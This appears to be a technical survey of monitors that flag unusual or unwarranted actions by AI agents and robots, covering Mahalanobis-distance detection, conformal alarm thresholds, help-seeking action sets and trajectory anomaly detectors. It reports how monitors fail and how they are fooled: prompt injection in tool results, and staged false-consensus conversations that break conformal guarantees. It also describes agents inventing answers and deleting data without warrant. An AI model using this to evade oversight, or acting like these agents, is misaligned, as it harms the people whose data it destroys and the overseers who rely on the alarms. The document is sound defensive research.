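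In the Atari experiments in the 2021 preprint of this work, the researchers reduced the policy's internal states to 50 dimensions and scored each new state by its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest action mean. They raised an alarm when the score exceeded the chi-squared threshold, which is about 67.5 for 50 dimensions and a 5% false-alarm rate. In six games, they mixed equal numbers of ordinary and abnormal frames, so chance accuracy was 50%. The abnormal frames contained random noise or changes designed to fool the policy, or came from a different game.

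Detection by Mahalanobis distance was 88% to 99.8% accurate when the changes were designed to fool the policy, and 50% to 74% accurate when they were random noise. On frames from other games, accuracy was within about one percentage point of chance in 8 of 12 tests.

A robust version did much better. It estimates the mean and covariance from the most tightly packed part of the data, so a few outliers can't stretch the Gaussian. On frames from other games, its accuracy was above 80% in 10 of 12 tests and averaged 86%, compared with 59% for the plain version. Its accuracy was below chance in one of the two exceptions, where a policy trained on Asterix was shown frames from Space Invaders.

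Some of this difference may come from the threshold. In the racing game Enduro, the robust version's accuracy was 95.9% for five of the six kinds of abnormal frame. It would score this if it caught every abnormal frame but also flagged about 8% of ordinary frames, more than the intended 5%. The plain version reached 99.4% on some of the same tests, so it can have flagged at most 1.2% of ordinary frames. The chi-squared threshold was apparently too low for the robust version and too high for the plain one, which might have caught more abnormal frames with a lower threshold. The 2024 version of MDX adds a variant that uses conformal prediction and does not assume a Gaussian.

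The robust estimate could also help when an approval log contains some wrongly approved actions, if they are few and unlike the rest. It would not remove the influence of a habit such as deleting unused archives, because those deletions are in the tightly packed part of the data.

MDX measures familiarity rather than support because it uses the nearest action mean. The researchers also used it while a policy was still learning. Learning changes the internal states, so they had to keep re-estimating the means and covariances from recent data. In that setting, the full covariance was no longer always better than scaling each number separately. Developers who fine-tune an agent after building a monitor should likewise recompute the monitor's means and covariance.

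### Failures of robot models

A distance computed from a robot's camera images can show when the robot is in trouble. *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025) describes a robot that scoops rice. With the weakest policy, the distance peaked at about 160 when the spoon moved outside the target bowl and the robot got stuck. But the best policy had similar distances to a less successful one, so the distance did not fully explain which policy worked better. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) uses such a signal to switch to a backup controller.

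In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test on vision-language-action models. Their detector combines a Mahalanobis distance with a check on the robot's plans and needs no examples of failure. They tested it on π0.5 (3.6 billion parameters) and X-VLA (0.9 billion).

These models plan a series of movements at a time, carry out the first few and then plan again. To make a plan, they start from random numbers and turn them into movements step by step. Their internal states therefore depend partly on the random numbers, which have nothing to do with the scene. Seligmann and colleagues remove this variation in the following way:

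1. They draw one set of random numbers and use it for every measurement.
2. They run the model on each example in its fine-tuning data and record the features just before the final layer. There is one vector, or token, for each movement in the plan.
3. They compute a separate mean and covariance for each position in the plan.
4. While the robot works, they compute the squared distance for every position and take the largest.

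Taking the largest distance lets a single unusual movement in the plan raise an alarm. Separate statistics matter because the features vary with how far ahead the model is planning. A language model doesn't need the fixed random numbers if the monitor reads its state before it writes anything, since that state depends only on the input text. But a monitor that reads the state at several points in a tool call should probably keep separate statistics for each point.

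The second check compares the unexecuted part of the robot's last plan with the start of its new one. If the two keep differing, the robot is probably failing. Seligmann and colleagues divide the difference by the robot's speed, because the same difference matters more in slow, precise work. They then smooth the result over time. The combined detector raises an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold.

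The detectors were tested on six real tasks, with about 80 attempts for each model and task. The tasks included stacking, opening drawers and operating a mixer according to an instruction. The detectors were also tested on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that varies the LIBERO tasks to measure how well a model handles the changes.

The table shows average results on LIBERO-Plus. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of failures caught. The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes both over all thresholds, with 1 being a perfect score. The time score reflects how far into a failed attempt the alarm comes, with a penalty for missed failures. Lower time scores are better.

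| | X-VLA: precision-recall area | X-VLA: time score | π0.5: precision-recall area | π0.5: time score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Agreement between plans | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Alarm from either | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.47 |

On both models, the Mahalanobis distance was less accurate than the check on plans. It warned earlier on X-VLA but not on π0.5. Seligmann and colleagues report that the distance typically warned earlier when the two detectors were about equally accurate, since it needs no smoothing and doesn't have to wait for the robot to move erratically.

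The figures for the two models are not directly comparable, because random alarms would have a precision-recall area equal to the share of attempts that fail. The published error rates imply that X-VLA failed in about a third or more of the simulated attempts and π0.5 in a tenth to a quarter, so some of the drop from 0.87 to 0.64 may come from π0.5 failing less often.

On the real tasks, the distance had an average area under the precision-recall curve of 0.91 for X-VLA and 0.72 for π0.5, compared with about 0.95 and 0.83 for the check on plans. Adding the distance to that check didn't improve average accuracy on either the real or the simulated tasks, so its main benefit was earlier warnings, mostly for X-VLA. The distance did better than the check on plans on some tasks where a robot kept repeating a failed movement or fell back on default movements that didn't suit the scene, since successive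 plans can agree in those cases.

Two of the design choices made a large difference. Using a single mean and covariance for all positions lowered the distance's precision-recall area from 1.00 to 0.67 for X-VLA on a kitchen task. Seligmann and colleagues tested the fixed random numbers with a different score that used the same features. For π0.5, varying the random numbers and reading the features at every planning step lowered that score's area from 0.73 to 0.49. Even with fixed numbers, the result depends partly on which ones the developers draw. For π0.5 on the kitchen task, the 95% confidence interval over three draws ran from 0.41 to 0.82.

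Even when the distance ranks attempts well, a poorly set threshold can also cause it to miss most failures. When the researchers set the threshold from only 20 successful attempts, the distance caught 7% of X-VLA's failures on a task with blocks, even though its area under the precision-recall curve there was 0.83. They explain that one unusual success among the 20 can push the threshold far too high.

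Running both checks increased the time per plan from 136 to 139 milliseconds for X-VLA and from 77 to 78 for π0.5, or about 1% to 2%. Preparing the distance for one task took a little over an hour, nearly all of it spent running the model on the fine-tuning data. Two more complicated ways of scoring the same features had similar average results but took more than twice as long to prepare.

Computing the distance requires the fine-tuning data, which may be very large or unavailable to a firm that uses somebody else's model. The detector also offers no formal guarantee of safety, and it misses failures in which both the features and the movements look normal. Seligmann and colleagues give the examples of a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction. The closest thing to an unwarranted action in these tests is a robot smoothly carrying out a task nobody asked for. To catch such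 failures, they suggest adding a vision-language model that judges whether the robot is doing what the instruction means.

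## Setting the alarm threshold with conformal prediction

Developers must choose a threshold before a neighbour count or a Mahalanobis distance can trigger an alarm. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from the ranks of the calibration scores. Unlike the chi-squared threshold, it doesn't require the states to be Gaussian. It limits the rate of false alarms for any score, provided that new decisions are exchangeable with the calibration decisions.

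### A proof by ranks

Until now, the p-value of a decision has been the share of calibration scores at least as large as its own. The guarantee requires a small correction that counts the new decision along with the n calibration decisions:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new score) / (n + 1).

For the pending deletion in the first example, this raises the p-value from 2/20 = 0.10 to 3/21 ≈ 0.14.

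*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence as exchangeable if reordering it does not change its joint distribution. Independent decisions from one unchanging source are exchangeable, and so are decisions drawn at random without replacement from a fixed set.

Under exchangeability, the corrected p-value is a or less with a probability of at most a:

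1. Rank the n + 1 scores from largest to smallest, breaking ties at random. The new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks.
2. If the new score has rank r, then r − 1 calibration scores rank above it and are at least as large. The p-value is therefore at least r/(n + 1).
3. So the p-value can be a or less only if r is at most a(n + 1).
4. At most a(n + 1) of the n + 1 ranks meet this condition, so the probability is at most a.

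With 20 calibration decisions and a threshold of 10%, a(n + 1) is 2.1. The monitor stops a new decision only if it has rank 1 or 2, which happens with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. If the monitor used the uncorrected p-value, which DkNN reports as credibility, it would also stop a decision with rank 3. Without ties, this would raise the rate to 14.3%.

The proof holds whatever the score measures, but developers must compute it the same way for old and new decisions. If the calibration decisions were also in the reference set, each would be its own nearest neighbour and would tend to look better supported than a new decision.

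### How many calibration decisions a threshold needs

A new decision that scores higher than all n calibration decisions has a p-value of 1/(n + 1), the lowest possible. A monitor with a threshold of 0.1% therefore needs at least 999 calibration decisions to be able to raise an alarm.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that the developers might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that developers usually have only one such set, and an unlucky one can make the false-alarm rate too high for as long as they use it. With 19 independent calibration decisions and a threshold of 5%, the monitor stops any decision that scores higher than all 19. The chance that it stops more than 10% of ordinary decisions is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. With 99 calibration decisions, the chance is about 2.5%.

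*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) sets thresholds so that the actual rate is within the limit with 95% confidence. This takes about three times as many cases, and they must be independent as well as exchangeable.

| Limit on false alarms | Fewest cases for the average guarantee | Fewest cases for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

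With these minimum numbers, the threshold is the highest calibration score, so a single unusual decision can distort it, as in Seligmann and colleagues' test with 20 successful attempts. Developers should collect several times the minimum if they can.

### A limit on false alarms only

The guarantee covers decisions like those in the calibration set. It does not limit how many unwarranted actions the monitor misses or what share of its alarms are false. That share also depends on how rare unwarranted actions are. Even a monitor that scored decisions at random would satisfy the guarantee. At a threshold of 5%, it would stop about 5% of ordinary decisions and miss about 95% of unwarranted actions.

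A much better score can still miss nearly everything at a strict threshold. Gao tested activation classifiers on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the results of an agent's tools. One classifier had an AUROC of 0.92 for predicting whether the agent would carry out the instructions. At the threshold for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried them out in at least one attempt.

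To limit misses similarly, developers need examples of unwarranted actions. Suppose they have 19 unwarranted deletions and stop every action that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring one. If a twentieth unwarranted deletion is exchangeable with the others, the chance that it scores lower than all 19 and gets through is at most 5%. But this threshold may also stop many ordinary decisions, and the next mistake may be unlike any on record. *Learn then Bet* (2026) proves limits on both false alarms and misses for an agent monitor that learns from complete runs, but the limits on misses also depend on suitable examples of runs that needed intervention.

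Unwarranted actions in the calibration set can make the monitor more likely to miss new ones. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains why outliers in that set tend to make p-values conservative, so that the monitor raises fewer false alarms than the limit allows. Suppose 10 of 999 calibration decisions were unwarranted deletions that somebody approved by mistake, and they have the ten highest scores. At a threshold of 1%, the monitor stops a new action only if fewer than ten calibration scores are at least as high. A new unwarranted action must therefore score higher than at least one of those ten deletions to trigger an alarm.

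### From single decisions to whole jobs

A low rate of false alarms per decision can still mean that most jobs have one. If a job takes 200 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

There would be two false alarms per job on average. This would hold even if the steps were not independent, but the alarms might then cluster in fewer jobs. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found that errors at different steps of real agent runs were correlated, since each step builds on the agent's earlier outputs. Without knowing how the steps depend on each other, we can say only that the chance of at least one false alarm in a job is between 1% and 100%.

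Developers could divide the false-alarm limit for a job by its number of steps. To keep false alarms to 5% of 200-step jobs, they would set a limit of 0.025% per step. This is valid even if the steps are dependent, but it requires at least 3,999 calibration decisions.

Calibrating on whole jobs, also called episodes, is easier. For each calibration job, the developers record only the largest score of any step. With 99 jobs and a limit of 5%, they set the threshold at the 95th smallest of these scores. A new job triggers a false alarm only if its own largest score exceeds the threshold, which would place it among the top five of 100. If the jobs are exchangeable, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%, however strongly the steps within a job depend on each other. The monitor can compare each step with the threshold as it happens, without waiting for the job to end.

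The calibration jobs must run to the end without interruptions from the monitor, or their largest scores will be too low. The guarantee covers a new job only up to its first alarm, since the administrator's response may change what follows. The threshold will be much higher than one set for single steps, so the monitor will miss more unwarranted actions. To trigger an alarm, an action must have weaker support than almost any action in an ordinary job.

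A threshold that changes during the job can recover some of this loss. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes a robot monitor whose threshold at each moment depends on the typical score of successful runs at that moment and how much those scores vary. The threshold can be stricter where successful runs rarely score high, while the limit on false alarms still applies to the whole run.

### A separate threshold for dangerous actions

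A single false-alarm limit for all decisions can hide large differences between kinds of decisions. If 0.5% of the storage agent's decisions are deletions of production volumes, the monitor could stop every one of them and still keep its overall false-alarm rate below 1%. A common threshold could also be too lenient. Suppose warranted production deletions usually score between 0 and 2, while other ordinary decisions often score up to 6. A production deletion that scored 5 would be very unusual for its kind but would stay below the common threshold.

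To avoid both problems, developers can divide the calibration set into groups and compare each new decision only with its own group. This method is called Mondrian conformal prediction. The proof applies within each group, and the overall rate also stays within the limit because it is an average of the group rates. Developers must define the groups without looking at the scores.

The most dangerous actions are often the rarest, which makes it hard to collect enough examples of them. If the firm has good reason to delete a production volume twice a month, it needs about ten months to collect 19 examples and more than four years to collect 99. By then, the early examples may no longer represent its work. With only eight examples of restoring a backup, the smallest possible p-value is 1/9, so a threshold of 10% or less would never raise an alarm. The developers would also have to divide those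 eight between the calibration set and the reference set.

Gao had too few calibration cases when testing a browser agent in customer-management software. The test had 23 independent cases, but a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate with 95% confidence requires at least 29. There was therefore no valid threshold, and the monitor raised no alarms. Its false-alarm rate was zero only for that reason, so the result is not evidence that the monitor worked.

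Developers could pool similar actions, such as all deletions that nobody can undo, but the limit on false alarms for the whole pool might not hold for each kind of action. They could also accept more false alarms for dangerous actions, since a limit of 10% requires only nine examples. Asking unnecessarily before deleting a production volume does little harm compared with losing it. If there are fewer than nine examples, the agent should always ask.

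### Asking unless exactly one action is plausible

Conformal prediction can also produce a set of plausible actions. The system scores every candidate action and keeps those whose scores do not exceed the threshold. If the calibration scores are those of the correct actions, the set for a new decision contains the correct action with probability at least 1 − a. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method in which a robot acts if the set contains exactly one action and otherwise asks a person.

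In KnowNo, a language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model assigns a probability to each option, and the nonconformity score is 1 minus that probability. Suppose somebody asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. If both options pass the threshold, the robot asks which bowl the person means. As long as people answer correctly, the plan fails only when the correct step does not pass the threshold.

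In multi-step tasks, Ren and colleagues could not calibrate each step separately, because the robot's actions affect the situations it faces later. For each calibration sequence, they used the step where the correct action had the lowest probability. This corresponds to taking the largest nonconformity score in a job. They calibrated on 400 examples, which took about four hours to label.

In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. It completed 74% of tasks, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. But the robot asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. In a kitchen task with a target of 85%, planning with GPT-3.5 still reached the target despite the model's bias toward some answer letters, but it required help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2.

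The guarantee therefore does not show how much the agent can do alone. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) distinguishes between the chance that the correct action is missing from at least one step's set and the share of runs in which the agent asks for help. Conformal prediction limits the chance of missing a correct action, but developers have to measure how often the agent asks for help.

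An action set based on the model's probabilities also differs from a test of whether training examples support an action. Suppose the set includes every action with a probability of at least 15%. If the storage agent's model gives 70% to a deletion and 25% to a copy, the set contains both, so the agent asks. Then the firm introduces an unfamiliar type of storage, and the model gives 97% to a deletion. The set contains only the deletion, so the agent goes ahead. A monitor that measures the distance to past deletions could stop the agent, because the state is far from all of them. The set's guarantee doesn't cover this case, since the calibration decisions did not include this type of storage.

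Developers can instead build the set from support scores by keeping every action whose p-value is above the threshold. In a strange state, this set may be empty, which means that no action has enough support. An empty set can mean something else with other scores. In *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) explain that with a score like KnowNo's, an empty set usually indicates a highly ambiguous input, but with some cumulative scores it indicates extreme confidence, so they accept the model's answer there.

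Bary and colleagues also use the set to decide whom to ask. They choose the expert who has been most accurate at telling apart the options in the set. If the storage agent can't decide between deleting and copying, it would ask the administrator with the best record on those two actions, even if another administrator is more accurate overall.

*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses nearest neighbours to decide when to ask a person. Three language models discuss a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system calculates the leading answer's average probability and its margin over the runner-up. It finds the 128, 256 or 512 calibration cases closest on these two measures and computes the share in which the leading answer was correct. It then subtracts one allowance for differences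 between the cases and another for chance. If the result is high enough, the system answers; otherwise, it continues the discussion or defers to a person.

Labelling neighbours as right or wrong comes closer to measuring warrant than counting matching actions does. On four sets of questions, the system answered 28% to 84% of the questions by itself, with 89% to 97% accuracy. A threshold on the models' confidence did about as well when the researchers tuned it to answer the same share. The system's guarantee rests on an assumption similar to local generalization and requires many examples. Even if all 512 neighbours were correct, the system could guarantee only about 92% accuracy after allowing for chance. Guaranteeing 99% for a single state would take roughly 30,000 neighbours.

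### When the work no longer resembles the calibration set

An agent's own work can break exchangeability. Suppose developers calibrate the monitor while the storage system is full of plainly expired test disks. After a few months, the agent has deleted those, and most of the remaining disks have no clear purpose. Warranted deletions may now have higher scores, although neither the agent nor the monitor has changed. Calibrating on whole jobs doesn't solve this, because the new jobs differ from the ones used for calibration.

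People may also adapt to the system. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) studies people who work on a problem with an AI over several rounds. The AI's suggestions influence what the person proposes next, so a threshold set on earlier data may not suit the new conversation. Similarly, employees whose requests keep triggering alarms may start to word their requests differently.

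Tasks can drift without such feedback. On AgentDojo, Gao used 100 calibration cases to set a threshold meant to give at most 10% false alarms, but the monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 test cases (18.7%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of that many would have been about 0.2%. The robot monitor in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, by contrast, gave successful runs similar scores on familiar and new tasks, so its thresholds seemed to carry over to the new ones. Developers have to check whether thresholds carry over in their own agent's work.

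Other agents can break the guarantee on purpose. Hu and Su (2026) tested this in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, using four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. They calibrated answer sets on questions each model answered alone, so that 90% of the sets contained the correct answer. When they added to the same questions an invented conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer, the share fell to 74%. When the other models disagreed among themselves or all gave the correct answer, it rose to about 94%.

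The drop is much larger for some questions than the average suggests. Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities and looked at the tenth of questions where confidence in the correct answer was just high enough to include it. For these questions, the share of sets with the correct answer fell from 87% to 47%. An attacker could find vulnerable questions without knowing the answers. Attacking the 10% of questions with the lowest reported confidence could reduce the share for those questions from 92% to 52%, while the overall share fell only from 90% to 86%.

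Hu and Su also tested the rule of acting only when the set contains one answer. For 12% of the questions where the false conversation changed the combined prediction from correct to wrong, the set contained only the wrong answer, so the system would have acted on it without asking anyone. For the larger model Qwen2.5-32B, the figure was 71%.

These tests used the models' probabilities, so they don't show how a support monitor would respond. If another agent falsely tells the storage agent that the finance archive is no longer needed, the message may produce an unusual internal state and trigger an alarm. But the state could also resemble those from past cases in which a colleague truthfully confirmed that a disk was obsolete, and the deletion would then look well supported.

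### Reweighting the scores or moving the threshold

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a change in how often different situations occur. The calibration decisions and the new one each get a weight, equal to the probability of the decision's situation now divided by that situation's probability during calibration. The p-value is the new decision's weight plus the total weight of the calibration decisions that score at least as high as the new one, divided by the total weight of all these decisions.

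Suppose 90 of 100 calibration decisions concerned test disks and 10 concerned production volumes, but the agent now works on both equally often. A test-disk decision gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, and a production decision gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. A new production decision has a score that one test-disk decision and three production decisions match or exceed. Its ordinary p-value is 5/101 ≈ 0.05, but its weighted p-value is

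(0.56 + 3 × 5 + 5) / (90 × 0.56 + 10 × 5 + 5) ≈ 0.20.

The high score is fairly normal for production volumes, which were rare during calibration. To use this method, developers have to know or estimate how the mix of situations has changed. Scores within each kind of situation must also follow the same distribution as before. If the agent acts on a type of storage absent from the calibration set, the weight is infinite and the p-value is 1, so the monitor would never stop an action on that storage.

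Weighting did not help against the false conversations either. Hu and Su treat the question as the situation, and since the questions did not change, every weight is 1. Including the conversation in the situation would not work, because an attacker could keep changing it, leaving no fixed probability from which to compute a weight. Calibrating each model separately left three of the four well short of 90%.

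Calibrating on answers given under pressure restored 90% coverage, but it requires knowing in advance which questions the attacker will choose. It also made the prediction sets much larger, so the system acted alone on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% before the attack.

Adaptive methods move the threshold as results come in. Say the score is the number of disagreeing neighbours out of ten and the target is 5% false alarms. After each false alarm, the monitor raises its threshold by 0.95. After each warranted action that it lets through, it lowers the threshold by 0.05. If there are F false alarms in 1,000 warranted decisions, the threshold changes by

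0.95F − 0.05(1,000 − F) = F − 50.

The scores lie between 0 and 10, so the threshold can move by at most 11 in total. F must therefore be between 39 and 61, and the false-alarm rate between 3.9% and 6.1%, however the agent's work changes.

To apply this rule, the monitor needs feedback on whether each action was warranted. Noorani and colleagues' method needs similar feedback. It keeps its thresholds fixed during each problem and adjusts them once the correct answer is known. Its guarantee requires no assumptions about the problems or the people, but it limits the share of errors over time, not the risk in any particular case.

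A storage administrator can say whether an alarm was false, but usually nobody checks the actions that raised no alarm. The administrator's feedback may also be wrong. If a tired administrator approves an unwarranted deletion, the monitor records a false alarm and raises its threshold, which makes it more likely to miss the next unwarranted deletion.

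## Following a language-model agent through many steps

Calibrating on whole jobs limits false alarms over many steps, but the monitor still scores each action by comparing a single decision state with stored ones. This comparison is harder when the agent is a language model in the middle of a long job. Its decision state before each tool call depends on the user's request, everything it has written so far and every result its tools have returned. An action may also be wrong only because of something that happened many steps earlier.

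Suppose the storage agent tries to copy a volume at step 13 and is about to delete the original at step 14. The deletion is warranted if the copy succeeded, but if the copy failed because the target disk was full, it would destroy the firm's only version of the data. The two histories differ by one line among thousands of words, so both decision states may have nearly the same neighbours, most of which led to a deletion.

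Repetition can also turn a reasonable action into a mistake. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) labelled the errors in failed agent runs by hand. They accepted a search that found nothing as normal exploration, but counted repeating the same search as an error.

Similar steps also recur in different kinds of job. When the storage agent moves data to a cheaper disk, it copies the data and then routinely deletes the original, but when it makes a backup, it has to keep the original. Nearby training examples of moves could therefore support deleting the original during a backup. Searching only among examples of the same kind of job would prevent this, but it leaves fewer examples to compare.

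An early mistake can make a later action look better supported. Suppose the agent guesses at step 12 that nobody needs the finance archive, and writes this down. By step 20 the note is part of its input, so the nearest training examples come from jobs where somebody had checked that a disk was obsolete, and deleting the archive looks normal. An alarm would have been more useful at step 12, though the agent was only writing a note then.

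### Learning how successful runs unfold

Yeh and colleagues' method, OAT, learns how an agent's internal states normally change over a run. It trains only on successful runs, so nobody has to label individual steps for training. It works as follows:

1. For each step, OAT averages a language model's final-layer activations over all the tokens the agent wrote in that step. It then reduces the average to 64 numbers, the vector hₜ.
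2. It spaces the steps evenly between 0 (the user's request) and 1 (the last step) and draws a smooth curve X through their vectors.
3. A small neural network, f, determines how a hidden state z changes along this curve, starting from the request.
4. A linear map turns z into an expected vector ĥₜ for each step. Training adjusts the networks so that the expected vectors match the actual ones in successful runs.
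5. The score of a step in a new run is the squared distance between the two, ‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖².

The third step uses a neural controlled differential equation:

z(u) = z(0) + ∫₀ᵘ f(v, z(v)) (dX/dv) dv.

The term dX/dv is the direction and speed of the curve at point v, so what the agent does keeps influencing z. Without this term, the request alone would determine the expected course of the run, even though an agent can often complete a task in several ways. OAT also has a gate, a second small network that multiplies each component of dX/dv by a number between 0 and 1. Movements unlike those in the training runs might distort the later expected vectors, and the gate can damp them.

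Yeh and colleagues tested two ways to decide which steps to flag. One flags the three steps with the highest scores. The other flags steps that score above a conformal threshold, set at the 80th percentile of step scores in held-out successful runs. They also used those runs to decide when to stop training, which weakens the conformal guarantee because steps in those runs may score lower than steps in new successful runs.

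### Finding the errors in failed runs

The training runs came from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which an agent answers questions using real software tools. The model Qwen3.5-27B produced 103 successful runs and 88 failed runs. Yeh and colleagues used about 80% of the successful runs for training and the failed runs for testing. The failed runs had 7.3 steps on average, of which 1.6 contributed to the failure.

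A second test used Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs in which several agents based on GPT-4o worked together. Annotators marked the first decisive error in each run. The table compares OAT with two OpenAI models that identified likely errors from the text of each run. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. AUROC here measures how well a method ranks the steps within a run.

| | MCP-Atlas: F1 | MCP-Atlas: AUROC | Who&When: F1 | Who&When: AUROC |
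|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random step | 0.255 | 0.529 | 0.137 | 0.547 |
| Isolation forest | 0.411 | 0.589 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 0.212 | 0.509 | 0.151 | 0.566 |
| GPT-5 | 0.181 | 0.515 | 0.152 | 0.584 |
| OAT, three highest scores | 0.420 | 0.629 | 0.225 | 0.758 |
| OAT, conformal threshold | 0.435 | 0.629 | 0.211 | 0.758 |

OAT's F1 on MCP-Atlas is about twice that of the prompted models, but those models did worse than random guessing. OpenAI has also released much stronger models since, so the comparison is weak evidence of what prompting can achieve now.

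Isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, is a more informative baseline. It scores steps separately and ignores their order, yet its F1 was only 0.024 below OAT's best. Most of the benefit on MCP-Atlas therefore seems to come from looking for unusual steps, and only a little from modelling how the run unfolds.

Naming several steps also raises F1, even when the steps are chosen at random. In a seven-step run with one error, one random guess has an expected F1 of 1/7, or 0.14, while three guesses have an expected F1 of 0.21. The random baseline names only one step, so comparing it with the version of OAT that names three overstates OAT's advantage. The AUROC does not depend on the number of steps named, and OAT's 0.629 on MCP-Atlas is modest.

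The higher AUROC on Who&When depends on adjusting the Who&When vectors before scoring so that their variances and correlations match those of the MCP-Atlas vectors. Yeh and colleagues estimated this adjustment from the same runs they tested on, though without using error labels. When they estimated it from other Who&When runs instead, every measure fell, and OAT was only competitive with GPT-5. A firm applying such a detector to a new kind of work would first need a collection of runs from that work.

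Other experiments show which parts of the method matter:

- Removing the gate lowered the AUROC on Who&When by 0.172 but raised it on MCP-Atlas by 0.028.
- Letting the request alone determine the expected course made every measure worse.
- Using only the last token of each step was much worse than averaging over its tokens, perhaps because an error can appear in the middle of the agent's reasoning.
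- Later layers worked better than earlier ones, whereas most of the comparisons of layers for detecting errors favoured the middle of the network.
- Reading the runs with a different language model from the one that produced them reduced performance only slightly. A firm could therefore use an open model to check an agent whose activations it cannot access.
- Performance rose as the number of training runs grew from 25 to 90, and varied little between random samples once there were more than 50.

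One example shows how OAT can distinguish a mistake from its consequences. An agent had to find charging stations near the oldest hospital in the United States. It failed to look up the hospital at step 6, invented an answer at step 7 and then searched near the wrong place. OAT gave step 7 a very high score. The final answer, which followed logically from the invented one, got a more moderate score.

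### Why OAT is not yet an alarm

Yeh and colleagues apply OAT to runs that have already failed, so developers can use it to find out what went wrong but not as an advance warning. It is fast enough for live use, taking 7 milliseconds per MCP-Atlas run if the activations are already available and about a second if another model has to compute them. But the calculation needs the finished run. A step's position on the curve is its number divided by the total number of steps, which is unknown while the agent is still working. Later steps also affect the shape of the curve, so the score of step 14 can change after step 15.

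Yeh and colleagues tested a recurrent neural network that could run while the agent works, because it predicts each step's vector from only the request and the steps before it. It did worse than OAT on every measure.

It is also harder to decide whether a run contains an error than to find one in a failed run, where at least one step is usually wrong. With a threshold at the 80th percentile, a successful MCP-Atlas run of average length (7.2 steps) would trigger about 1.4 false alarms.

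A successful run can also include unwarranted actions. MCP-Atlas checks the claims in the agent's final answer. If the storage agent reduced the bill by deleting the finance archive, the run would count as a success under a check on the bill, and OAT would learn to treat such a deletion as normal.

In one case, an agent looking for a particular code change went through a long list page by page from step 5 to step 15, then wrongly reported that it could not find the change. OAT did not flag the report, but its scores had climbed throughout the search. If the rise also appears in scores computed without the later steps, a monitor could use such a rise to alert someone before the agent reaches a conclusion.

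### Reading the text instead of the activations

A detector can also follow a run through its text or tool log, which a firm can usually read without access to the model. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to judge whether a run is anomalous and name the first wrong step. They took about 34,000 good runs, changed a step in each, and had a language model write the rest of the run to fit the change.

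Some of these changes produce what Liu and colleagues call unwarranted continuation, in which the agent invents a plan after losing a tool it needs or carries on after a message that the task is complete. The storage agent would make the second mistake if it kept deleting disks after reaching the target for the bill. Each further deletion might have strong support from past cleanup jobs, but the history shows there is no longer any reason for it.

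The fine-tuned model had a macro-F1 of 81.8 out of 100, compared with 70.4 for the same model without fine-tuning. It identified the first wrong step and roughly described the error in 53.8% of cases, compared with 5.5% without fine-tuning. On simulated household tasks left out of its training data, it detected anomalies almost as well as a version trained on those tasks, with a macro-F1 of 83.1 against 83.8, but it was worse at locating the anomalies, scoring 38.3% against 52.5%.

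The errors in these tests were deliberate changes to one step, and a real agent's mistakes may be less obvious. Liu and colleagues propose checking the run at fixed intervals and returning to the state before the first error. This works for a text draft or a simulated kitchen, but a deleted volume may be impossible to restore, so a monitor for the storage agent would have to check before each deletion.

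*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trained a much smaller network on 5,752 good runs. A text encoder turns the task and each step into vectors. A recurrent network compresses the steps into 128 numbers and tries to reconstruct the sequence from them. Training also moves the compressed run closer to its own task and further from other tasks, so the detector can catch both a badly formed plan and a sensible plan for the wrong task. In a validation test, F1 was 0.75 with reconstruction alone, 0.82 with task matching alone and 0.92 with both.

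On runs into which GPT-5 had inserted one to three wrong steps, the detector had an F1 of 0.88 for one source of runs and 0.94 for another. It took 32 milliseconds per run, while prompted language models took more than half a second. The best of those models, Gemini Flash 1.5, had a slightly higher F1 on both sources combined, at 0.95 against the detector's 0.92.

Advani also reports that Trajectory Guard caught 86% of the runs in RAS-Eval, a set of attacks on agents, and 92% of those in Who&When. Neither set contained normal runs in this test, so a detector that flagged everything would have caught 100%. The figures therefore don't measure whether Trajectory Guard can tell failures from normal runs.

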